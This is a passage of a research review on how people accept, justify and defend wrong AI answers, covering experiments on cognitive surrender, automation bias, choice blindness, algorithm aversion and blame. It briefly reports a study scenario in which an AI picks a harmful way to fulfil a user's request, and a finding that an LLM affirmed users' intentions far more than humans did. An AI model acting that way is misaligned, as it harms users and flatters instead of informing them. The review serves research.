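Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced surrender without ending it, but the table also supports a less hopeful reading. Without payment and feedback, people scored about 12 points lower when the AI was wrong than when they worked alone. With them, the gap was about 19 points. The increase could be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without AI. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but there is no sign that they reduced the loss from a wrong AI. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback.

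The feedback did give these participants evidence that the AI made mistakes, and they still adopted 58% of the wrong answers they saw. But each time they were deciding whether to accept a new answer, and nobody asked them to reconsider an earlier answer or explain why they had believed it.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people who are unsure of an answer still say so when an AI offers them one. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the LLM they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time.

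Two of the experiments were nearly identical, but the second used recorded answers because the live model in the first sometimes failed to respond. The other three also put money at stake for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with stakes | AI, with stakes |
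|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version. Stakes had a small effect or none on how often people declined to answer, and the effect was about the same size with and without AI. The researchers had predicted that stakes would make people decline more often and that the AI would weaken this effect.

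In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, while people with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and were right 10% of the time. So the people without AI were quite well calibrated, and those with it were far too confident. With money at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

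These ratings may explain why stakes did so little. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth more than declining when

0.10p − 0.10(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/2.

Someone who is 73.5% sure should answer. Money gives people a reason to act on their doubts, but the people with AI had few. Those with both AI and money at stake declined only 2% of the time in that experiment and were right only 17% of the time, so on average they stood to lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

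In the second experiment, stakes made people consult the AI slightly less, on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4. Stakes also improved accuracy among people with AI by 5 to 7 points in all three experiments that included them. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that participants relied less on the advice when errors had consequences for them, but the researchers did not record whether anyone checked an answer elsewhere.

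The researchers argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the AI was almost always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that, since they received no feedback and AI tools often answer questions about films correctly. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 frequently got five of the six questions right. A participant who assumed that the tool was right three times out of four was mistaken about this tool on these questions, but answering made sense given that assumption.

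A stronger sign of overreliance is that people with nothing at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, averaged over the experiments. If they had used the AI only to fill gaps in their memory, they would have scored about the same with it. They must have given up correct answers or never tried to recall them. That can be reasonable when someone's memory is vague and the tool seems reliable, so the experiments are clearer evidence of misplaced trust than of careless thinking.

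Shaw told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that researchers should let participants choose whether to consult a live AI, because showing them an AI-generated answer in a hypothetical scenario is not the same (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*). On the film questions, though, people said "I don't know" about as rarely when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines, as when they had to ask for it.

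### Doctors trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

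Other physicians graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Because only half of the cases in the second group had planted errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large as the average drop. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

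The trial shows that a 20-hour course doesn't make doctors immune to wrong AI advice. The course may still have helped, since every participant had taken it and untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap between groups may reflect good advice helping the first group. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians with AI training a similar task to test whether nudges reduce the problem.

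Doctors can accept an LLM's errors, but they may also reject its correct suggestions. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the trial did not measure why access didn't help more. One possibility that Goh and colleagues raised is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

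### Trust, reasons and behavior

None of these experiments shows what people were thinking when they accepted a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between being skeptical of an answer, trying to verify it, and relying on it. The analyst who sends the 12% figure may have doubted it, or may have checked it against a press release that contained the same mistake. All 18 studies the paper compares examined reliance, six examined verification, and only two examined skepticism.

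The review by Blanchard and colleagues concerns AI advisers that an organization provides, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's internal assistant. Direct studies of these are rare, so the review had to draw mostly on experiments with search tools, quizzes and simulated advice. It found no adequate evidence on whether people are less careful when an organization seems to stand behind the answers than they would be with an ordinary search. It also warns against measuring satisfaction instead of behavior. In one experiment on choosing a car, people preferred searching with an LLM even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

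The reasons an AI gives may affect how much people want its advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the person's values favored but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another recommended the opposite option but gave reasons based on the person's own values. The third recommended the favored option and gave reasons based on the person's own values.

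People most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option. It received 40% of the choices, about 10 points more than the adviser that shared only their decision and 8 points more than the one that shared both. This preference weakened when people considered using the advisers for new tasks. People also rejected all three advisers more often as the tasks gave the AI more control, from 12% of the time when they would only consult one to 38% when it would act for them.

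Users might therefore find an error especially easy to accept, and later to defend, when it comes with reasons they already agree with. This is a guess, since these dilemmas had no correct answers. The "opposite" recommendation also contradicted what a person's questionnaire answers implied, which may not be what the person would have chosen. Park and colleagues measured which adviser people wanted to ask, and someone may want to hear an opposing view without intending to follow it.

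*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) provides the clearest evidence that trust need not change behavior. In the experiment, people entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The 572 participants included those who served as advisers.

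People rated the LLM as much more trustworthy than the human advisers and its advice as much more convincing, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet people who talked to the LLM gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a human and £30.40 for those who got no advice. None of these differences in donations was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect. Its results are compatible with the LLM having reduced donations by up to about £10, but a dramatic change is unlikely.

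The contrast with the puzzles probably comes from what people wanted from the AI. People solving a puzzle want the right answer and will usually drop a hunch for something better, while people deciding about a donation already have a preference. The amounts they named before the conversation strongly predicted what they finally gave. The LLM did little to challenge those preferences, affirming what the person intended to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the advisers suggested an amount, the average was also nearly the same, at about £36.

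Maier and colleagues did not plant any errors, and there is no correct amount to give to charity, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that people accept wrong answers to factual questions. But it shows that a researcher who asks people only how trustworthy or convincing they found an AI could badly misjudge what those people will do.

### From confidence to defense

The same caution applies to predicting how people will react when someone challenges a wrong answer. High confidence makes a defense more likely for an ordinary reason. Take the confidence ratings from the film questions as probabilities, and suppose that a friend says the answer is wrong. Suppose also that this friend objects four times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. The objection should then divide the odds of being right by four:

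with AI: 0.759 / 0.241 ≈ 3.15, and 3.15 / 4 ≈ 0.79, or a 44% chance of being right

without AI: 0.296 / 0.704 ≈ 0.42, and 0.42 / 4 ≈ 0.11, or a 10% chance of being right

The person with AI may well argue for the answer, while the person without AI should give in, although neither has rationalized anything. Confidence also has an effect earlier, because someone who is 76% sure has less reason to check an answer before putting it in a report. By the time someone objects, the report may have gone to a manager, which makes backing down embarrassing.

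These experiments don't show that people defend the AI's wrong answer, because participants never had to respond to evidence against an answer they had given. The groups without AI can't serve as the comparison for rationalizing either, because they never saw the AI's answer. High confidence can even help people correct themselves. In a 2001 study by Butterfield and Metcalfe, people answered general knowledge questions and then learned the right answers. They were more likely to remember a correction if they had been confident in their wrong answer, perhaps because surprise made them pay more attention. Someone who took an answer from an AI can also admit the mistake easily by blaming the AI.

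### Planted errors and short tasks

The AI was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and almost always in Marcoccia's. Researchers plant so many errors because rare ones are hard to study. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, 87% of people who ask it seven questions will see no errors. With error rates as high as those in the experiments, the results show how people react to a wrong answer but are little help in estimating how much harm AI does overall.

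The results of Shaw and Nave's first experiment illustrate the difference. A correct AI raised accuracy by 25.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3 points. If a share e of the AI's answers is wrong, the average effect of access is

25.2(1 − e) − 14.3e = 25.2 − 39.5e.

Access to the AI would raise accuracy unless the AI is wrong more than about 64% of the time. If it were wrong on 5% of the puzzles, accuracy would rise by about 23 points. People who "surrender" to such an AI are mostly better off, and Shaw told Dolan that surrender is not necessarily irrational.

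The calculation assumes that people treat the AI the same way regardless of how often it errs, which is doubtful. When errors are rare, people have less reason to become suspicious, so they may follow a wrong answer even more readily than participants in these experiments do. Dratsch and colleagues started with 10 correct suggestions for a similar reason. But people at work may learn where their tools are weak, and they can often look things up.

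Studies of breast screening suggest that an AI can help overall while still causing some errors. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In a small eye-tracking experiment, 10 British screening readers read images that included cancers the AI had missed. They typically found 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Missing these cancers was an error of omission, like overlooking a lawsuit that the AI's summary left out.

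The short tasks are a bigger problem for studying how people defend errors. Someone who has typed "10 cents" into a box can admit that the answer is 5 without facing a manager or throwing away 40 hours of work. Medical experiments are more realistic but share some of this limitation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomized trials of LLM support for diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation, doctors form hypotheses while they are still gathering information. A doctor who accepts an AI's early suggestion may base her next questions on it, then order a test and explain the likely diagnosis to the patient. If the suggestion is wrong, she has several decisions of her own to defend as well as the AI's.

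## Experiments on the reasons people give afterwards

Suppose nobody has doubted the 12% figure yet, and the analyst's manager asks why she used it. She might reply that it fit with the rest of the annual report, and sincerely believe this even if she never looked at the rest. Many psychology experiments have found that people confidently give reasons for their choices without knowing what led to those choices, and some recent experiments involve answers from an AI. Someone who invents a reason like this is not yet rationalizing an error, because she has seen no evidence against the answer.

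### Reasons for a choice one never made

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position and they talked about differences between the stockings instead. They knew which pair they had picked but were wrong about why they had picked it.

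Petter Johansson and colleagues reported in 2005 that people can also seem to be wrong about what they picked. They showed participants two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the other photograph instead. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants pointed out only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they didn't point out the swap, they usually explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Johansson's team called this choice blindness.

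Wu (2026) adapted the procedure to AI answers in *Aligning to Illusions*. Companies train LLMs partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators judge which of two answers is better and the model is trained on their judgments. Wu mainly wanted to know how mistaken judgments affect that training, and recruited 50 people online to act as annotators. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On half of the trials, a new page showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for a written justification. On four trials per person, or 200 in all, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice.

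Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Wu used LLMs to sort the justifications by the answer they drew on, and checked the sorting by hand. In 69 cases, the participant described the original answer as if it were still on the screen. In 42 cases, the justification drew on the swapped answer. The remaining 71 justifications, such as a comment that the response was good, were too vague to trace to either answer.

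One question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose a fairly sensible answer that traced the name to Venus, a planet that shines in the morning sky and came to be associated with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which falsely described Lucifer itself as a planet and as the brightest thing in the night sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing the statement about brightness.

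Cases like this one make up 21% of the swaps. That is a safer estimate than 91% of how often people gave reasons for an answer they had rejected. Counting all the vague justifications as well would raise the share to 56.5%. Wu takes the 69 justifications that matched the original answer as a sign that people remembered their choice and didn't notice the change. But a participant who started typing without reading the new page would have written the same thing.

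### Did people really fail to notice?

Participants may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi and colleagues ran two computer-based choice blindness experiments with 64 people. In the first, 41 people chose between color photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the trick, they looked at a sheet of all the pairs and identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. In the second experiment, which used faces as Johansson had, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Participants' pupils also widened at unreported swaps, and such widening usually indicates surprise.

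Some people who noticed the swaps kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Ten people in the first experiment never objected, and nine of them thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had come up with reasons for the picture in front of them. One person was visibly surprised by the first two swaps and then explained a choice they had not made.

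The later identifications probably overstate how much people noticed at the time. Someone who now knows that there were swaps and sees both photographs again can work out that she must have explained the one she likes less. A wider pupil also may not mean that the person was aware of the swap. In the experiment with faces, pupils widened even at swaps that people neither reported nor identified later.

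In Wu's experiment, 11 people objected to at least one swap, and another nine never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. The 91% must therefore include some cases where people noticed the swap and said nothing. But the 42 justifications that drew on the swapped answer still count as invented reasons, because a participant who praises an answer she knows is not hers is also making up a reason.

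People are also less likely to report a swap when they trust the researchers. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) gave 77 students a choice blindness task and staged a computer crash partway through for about two-thirds of them. An actor posing as a researcher then fixed the computer, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had no crash. The difference had faded by the last swap. In an online version with 442 people, the competent and incompetent groups differed only on the first swap.

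Staying quiet can be sensible. Suppose that an annotator remembers her choices correctly 90% of the time and thinks that the website shows the wrong answer once in 1,000 times. If the page does not match her memory, the chance that the website is at fault is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.009, or about 1%.

She should conclude that she misremembered. If she thinks the website is wrong one time in ten, the chance rises to 50% and she has good reason to speak up. Wu's participants probably had no reason to doubt the website, so their silence is poor evidence of how they would treat an answer they had been warned about.

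People may also change their minds. An annotator who sees the rejected answer by itself may decide it is better after all, and her reasons then describe a real but new preference. This is more likely when the choice was close. Several of Grassi's participants said it had been hard to choose between the two pictures, and people reported fewer swaps when the two faces were similarly attractive. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so many of their choices were probably close too.

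A change of mind could explain the 42 justifications that drew on the swapped answer, but it doesn't easily explain the 69 that described the original. Wu could have learned more by asking participants to choose again. Even a participant who had changed her mind would have been wrong to accept that she had preferred the swapped answer from the start.

### Remembering evidence that was not there

People can misremember evidence as well as choices. In a flight simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, professional pilots received an automated warning of an engine fire that the other instruments did not support. Pilots shut down the engine anyway, and many later recalled other signs of a fire that had not been there. A real fire usually produces several signs at once, so the pilots may have been filling in what they expected to see rather than protecting their pride.

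A false memory of this kind would make an AI's error much harder to correct. If the analyst remembers checking the 12% figure against a press release that she never opened, she will defend the figure in good faith. She may even weigh the evidence fairly, given what she thinks the evidence is. A coworker with no stake in the figure would be less confident than she is. Asking the analyst for her reasons would not reveal why, but a log of the files she had opened would show that the press release was not among them.

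### Losing track of the AI's part in the work

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, studied whether people can tell how well they have done with an AI's help. They had 246 Americans solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT-4o, and required them to send the model at least one message about each problem. Participants got about 13 problems right, three more than people who had taken the same test without AI in earlier research, but they thought they had got about 17 right.

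A second study with 452 people included its own group without AI and offered a bonus for accurately estimating one's own score. The people with AI still overestimated their scores, according to *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025). Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves most, as is usual, but with AI, weak and strong performers overestimated by similar amounts. In the first study, people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

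Most participants had pasted the problems into ChatGPT and accepted its answers. ChatGPT alone scored higher than the people who used it, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. They had done little reasoning of their own to assess, and their estimates of the joint score may mostly reflect how good they thought ChatGPT was. They could therefore overestimate that score without taking credit for the AI's work.

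Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, propose that people do take credit for work done with an LLM. They define the LLM fallacy as mistaking such work for evidence of one's own independent ability. They expect it when the model does something that would normally take expertise, the result reads fluently, and the exchange is smooth enough that the user loses track of who contributed what. For example, someone who gets working code from an LLM may think she can program. Unlike automation bias, which leads people to misjudge the AI's answer, the LLM fallacy leads them to misjudge their own ability, and it can occur even when the answer is right.

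Kim, Yu and Yi did not run an experiment. A direct test would ask people how well they could do the task alone, then have them do it without the AI. A study of students by Bastani and colleagues comes close. Fernandes and colleagues report that students in that study who practiced mathematics with ChatGPT did 48% better during practice but 17% worse than a control group in the exam. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), the students did not recognize this decline. But they could have overlooked how little they were learning without thinking of ChatGPT's answers as their own.

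Some evidence even suggests that people privately know the AI did the work. Kim, Yu and Yi cite research by Draxler and colleagues in which people did not fully feel that AI-generated text was theirs but still declared themselves its authors. If the analyst is like them, she might readily admit to herself that the LLM got the figure wrong but still defend it to her manager because her name is on the note.

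People also seem to underestimate how much an AI affects their moral judgments. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Its answers sometimes favored the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. Participants' judgments shifted toward the advice they received, even when they knew it came from ChatGPT. Yet most said they would have judged the same way without it. The advice was assigned at random, so if they were right, participants advised to favor the sacrifice and those advised to oppose it should have given similar judgments.

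Krügel and colleagues analyzed responses from only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited, excluding everyone who could not later identify both the adviser and the advice. Those who remained had paid attention to what they read, and less attentive users might be influenced less.

The arguments that came with the advice may not have mattered much. In a later experiment, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people followed recommendations about as readily without reasons as with them. A user who afterwards cites ChatGPT's argument as the basis for her judgment may therefore be overestimating how much the argument influenced her. The evidence is mixed, though. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), with about 40 people per group, conformity differed between people who heard an AI's reasons and people who heard only its verdict. The researchers suggest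 that reasons make an AI seem unbiased, which makes its influence harder to notice.

### Keeping the AI's errors and its reasons

In 2023, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people do a simulated medical diagnosis task with suggestions from an AI that made systematic errors. When participants later did the task alone, they kept making the same kind of error. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) describes this as inheriting the AI's error patterns.

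An inherited error is hard to find by checking one's own work. Suppose the analyst has learned from an LLM to count the sale of a building as ordinary revenue. If she recalculates the growth rate by hand, she will get 12% again and take it as independent confirmation. She can no longer catch this type of mistake in the LLM's work, even though she has not judged the colleague's objection unfairly.

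Spitzer's team tested whether people also pick up an AI's reasons. Their 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They did six alone, then 12 with help from GPT-4o, then another six alone. GPT-4o always gave the correct style. One group saw only its answer, another also saw a correct explanation, and a third saw the answer with a wrong explanation based on features of a different style. The wrong explanations mentioned only details visible in the photograph, so a glance at it would not show that they were wrong.

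At the end, participants described each style in their own words. An LLM graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human graders. The table shows the average scores.

| Help received | Accuracy during the main task | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
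| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had read wrong explanations described the styles worse than people who had seen only the answers, a statistically significant difference. Their descriptions were also worse than those of the other two groups, but those differences could be due to chance. The results did not support Spitzer and colleagues' prediction that wrong explanations would make people less accurate on their own afterwards. The group with wrong explanations was about as accurate as the group with answers alone. It was 9 points less accurate than the group with correct explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

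The researchers nevertheless conclude that wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task, partly because accuracy fell when the AI was removed. But it fell by 22.7 points for people given wrong explanations and by 22.5 points for people given none, so most of the fall must come from losing advice that was always right.

The experiment shows more clearly that people can learn to give an AI's wrong reasons while their own answers get no worse. A person who repeats such a reason is not making it up to protect herself, and would probably give it even if she had no stake in the answer. Someone who heard only her explanation might start to doubt a correct answer. The experiment could not show whether bad reasons also make people stick with a wrong answer, because the AI never gave a wrong answer.

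### From inventing a reason to defending an answer

Participants in these experiments never explained an AI's answer after learning that someone disputed it. Some of Grassi's participants knew that they were looking at the wrong photograph, but nobody had told them that their choice was bad. The annotator who vouched for the false answer about Lucifer might have dropped it immediately after seeing an encyclopedia entry.

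Giving reasons may still make a later defense more likely. Wu cites experiments in which swapped faces changed people's later choices, and others in which secretly reversed answers to political questions changed how people intended to vote. Students who wrote the essays arguing for higher tuition fees also became slightly more favorable to the increase. An analyst who has explained to her manager why 12% is plausible may therefore believe the figure a little more by the time her colleague objects.

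Choice blindness could also help researchers test for rationalization directly. People who choose an AI's answer usually liked it better from the start, so it is hard to tell whether they later defend it because they chose it. To separate the two with a swap, a researcher could take annotators who had rejected the false answer about Lucifer, tell a random half that they had chosen it, and tell the other half that another annotator had. Everyone would write a justification of the answer, see the same evidence that it was false, and estimate how likely it was to be correct. If those who believed they had chosen the answer gave higher estimates, an earlier liking for it could not be the reason.

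Some people would spot the swap. Dropping them would make the two groups no longer comparable, because the other group would still include people who would have spotted it. Keeping everyone in the analysis would avoid this, but it would make the effect look smaller than it is among people who believe the choice was theirs.

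## What people do when they learn the AI was wrong

Once the analyst sees 8% in the annual report, she can hardly keep arguing for the LLM's 12%, but she still has to decide whether to keep using the LLM and how to explain the mistake to her manager. Most experiments find that people trust an AI less after they see it make errors. This is the best evidence against the idea that people generally defend AI errors, but few participants had relied on the AI's answer before learning it was wrong.

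### Dropping an algorithm that errs

The classic experiments on algorithm aversion predate LLMs. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people read the applications of former MBA students and predict how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions along with the true results, another made 15 predictions and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for 10 more students, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentile points of the student's true rank.

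The model's predictions would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Three further studies found the same, including two on predicting airline passenger numbers in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Most participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, a difference that was statistically significant in three of the four studies.

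It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, but its predictions earned only $1.78 of a possible $10 bonus, which means they came within 5 points about 18% of the time. Still, many people who had seen both sets of results, and so knew how badly they had done themselves, bet on their own predictions.

These participants had their own forecasting to defend, not the model's. The experiments show that watching an algorithm doesn't automatically make people loyal to it, but are weaker evidence about someone who has already sent an algorithm's answer to her manager. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People who edit an LLM's answers before using them have similar control, so they may be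 slower to give up the tool.

### Errors by generative AI

A recent experiment found a milder reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to turn a written prompt into a diagram. The researchers varied whether one, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought using the tool was worth.

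The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who is indifferent to risk and thinks the tool will succeed with probability p should bid 50p cents, so these bids imply

27/50 = 54%, 24/50 = 48%, and 21/50 = 42%.

The tool had just succeeded 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Participants had to write their own prompts, which may explain why their bids were low overall. But even if they expected to write a usable prompt only 60% of the time, the chance of success implied by their bids should have been 24 points lower in the 50% group than in the 90% group. It was only 12 points lower, so participants lost some confidence in the tool, but less than its record justified.

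Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The bids differed by only about a cent, which could be chance.

Other experiments measured trust directly. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, which had 294 participants, one inaccurate piece of advice in the second round sharply reduced trust and willingness to rely on the adviser. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, trust fell over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable in another. The clinicians also rated incorrect recommendations lower before they learned which ones were incorrect, so some of their distrust did not depend on being told about the error.

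Trust can also recover for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, studied 512 people's reactions to a failure by an AI doctor. People regained more trust when the explanation attributed the failure to the AI itself rather than to something outside it, when the AI offered emotional support, and when the AI seemed more human.

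### How serious the error was and when it came

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine working as either military operators or social media moderators. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. Most saw it raise one false alarm, which was either serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point. The rest saw no errors.

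Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. In the military scenario, a serious final error lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error at all. In the social media scenario, no comparison was statistically significant.

The severity of an error is a good reason to trust a system less, but its timing usually isn't. If every image is equally informative, 13 correct answers out of 14 is the same record whether the error came first or last. A late error could mean that the system is getting worse, but one error is weak evidence of that. People who saw the error first then had 13 correct answers to reassure them before they gave a rating, while people who saw it last had no correct answers after it. The combined effect of severity and timing was weaker, and no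 longer statistically significant, when Freel and colleagues left out the people who saw no errors.

The researchers report that many participants "rationalized" the error, especially in the social media scenario, by citing the AI's overall accuracy or playing down the consequences. By the comparison test, this may not be rationalization. Nobody had relied on the AI's answers, and a tool can be useful despite one unimportant false alarm in 14. The analyst could likewise argue that the LLM is usually right and that four percentage points hardly matter. The first argument is a fair reason to keep using the LLM, but not to leave 12% in the note.

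### Who gets the blame

*Users taking the blame?* summarizes earlier research that found people tend to credit themselves when a technology works and blame it when it fails. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, looked for this pattern among 342 students at a Chinese university. Two-thirds of them could consult ChatGPT after giving a first answer to each question. They then gave a final answer, learned whether it was right and rated what had caused the result.

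Ren combined these ratings into an index of how much students credited themselves for success and blamed outside causes for failure. The index averaged 0.42 among students who just used ChatGPT and 0.21 among those who also had to reflect briefly before giving their final answer. The first group accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, so they had many errors to explain.

A high score can be fair to ChatGPT. A student who switched from a right answer to a wrong one on ChatGPT's advice can reasonably give it much of the blame, while one whose wrong answer it corrected has less reason to take the credit. The index would be better evidence of self-serving judgment if it compared people's explanations with how their answers changed.

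Other experiments suggest that people shift less blame onto an AI than onto a colleague. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. In the first study, people who imagined working with an AI rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who imagined working with another person. The gap was 9 to 14 points in the later studies. The researchers think this happens because people see an AI as having less freedom to act differently, which leaves the human as the one who could have stepped in.

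These results are compatible with Ren's. People may blame an AI more for failures than they credit it for successes, and still blame it less than they would blame a colleague. People also find it easier to accept responsibility for an imaginary mistake than for one that could cost them a bonus.

People blame an AI heavily when it seems to have acted on its own. In one story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), the AI chose a harmful way to carry out a user's request. The 50 people who read it rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. Users may therefore have a better excuse when the error comes from an AI that books travel or changes files by itself than when they copied a chatbot's answer.

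To other people, "the AI told me to" seems to be about as good an excuse as "a colleague told me to", or slightly worse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers divided responsibility between an adviser and someone who had acted selfishly on the adviser's recommendation. They assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, a difference of about two points, and punished the person equally in both cases.

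People who blame an AI may also blame the wrong one. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defense. They learned their results only after a series of decisions. After a bad game, players tended to fault one of the advisers and change their strategy in ways that had little to do with what had gone wrong. The experiment was small, but the problem is likely to grow as people use several AI systems for one piece of work.

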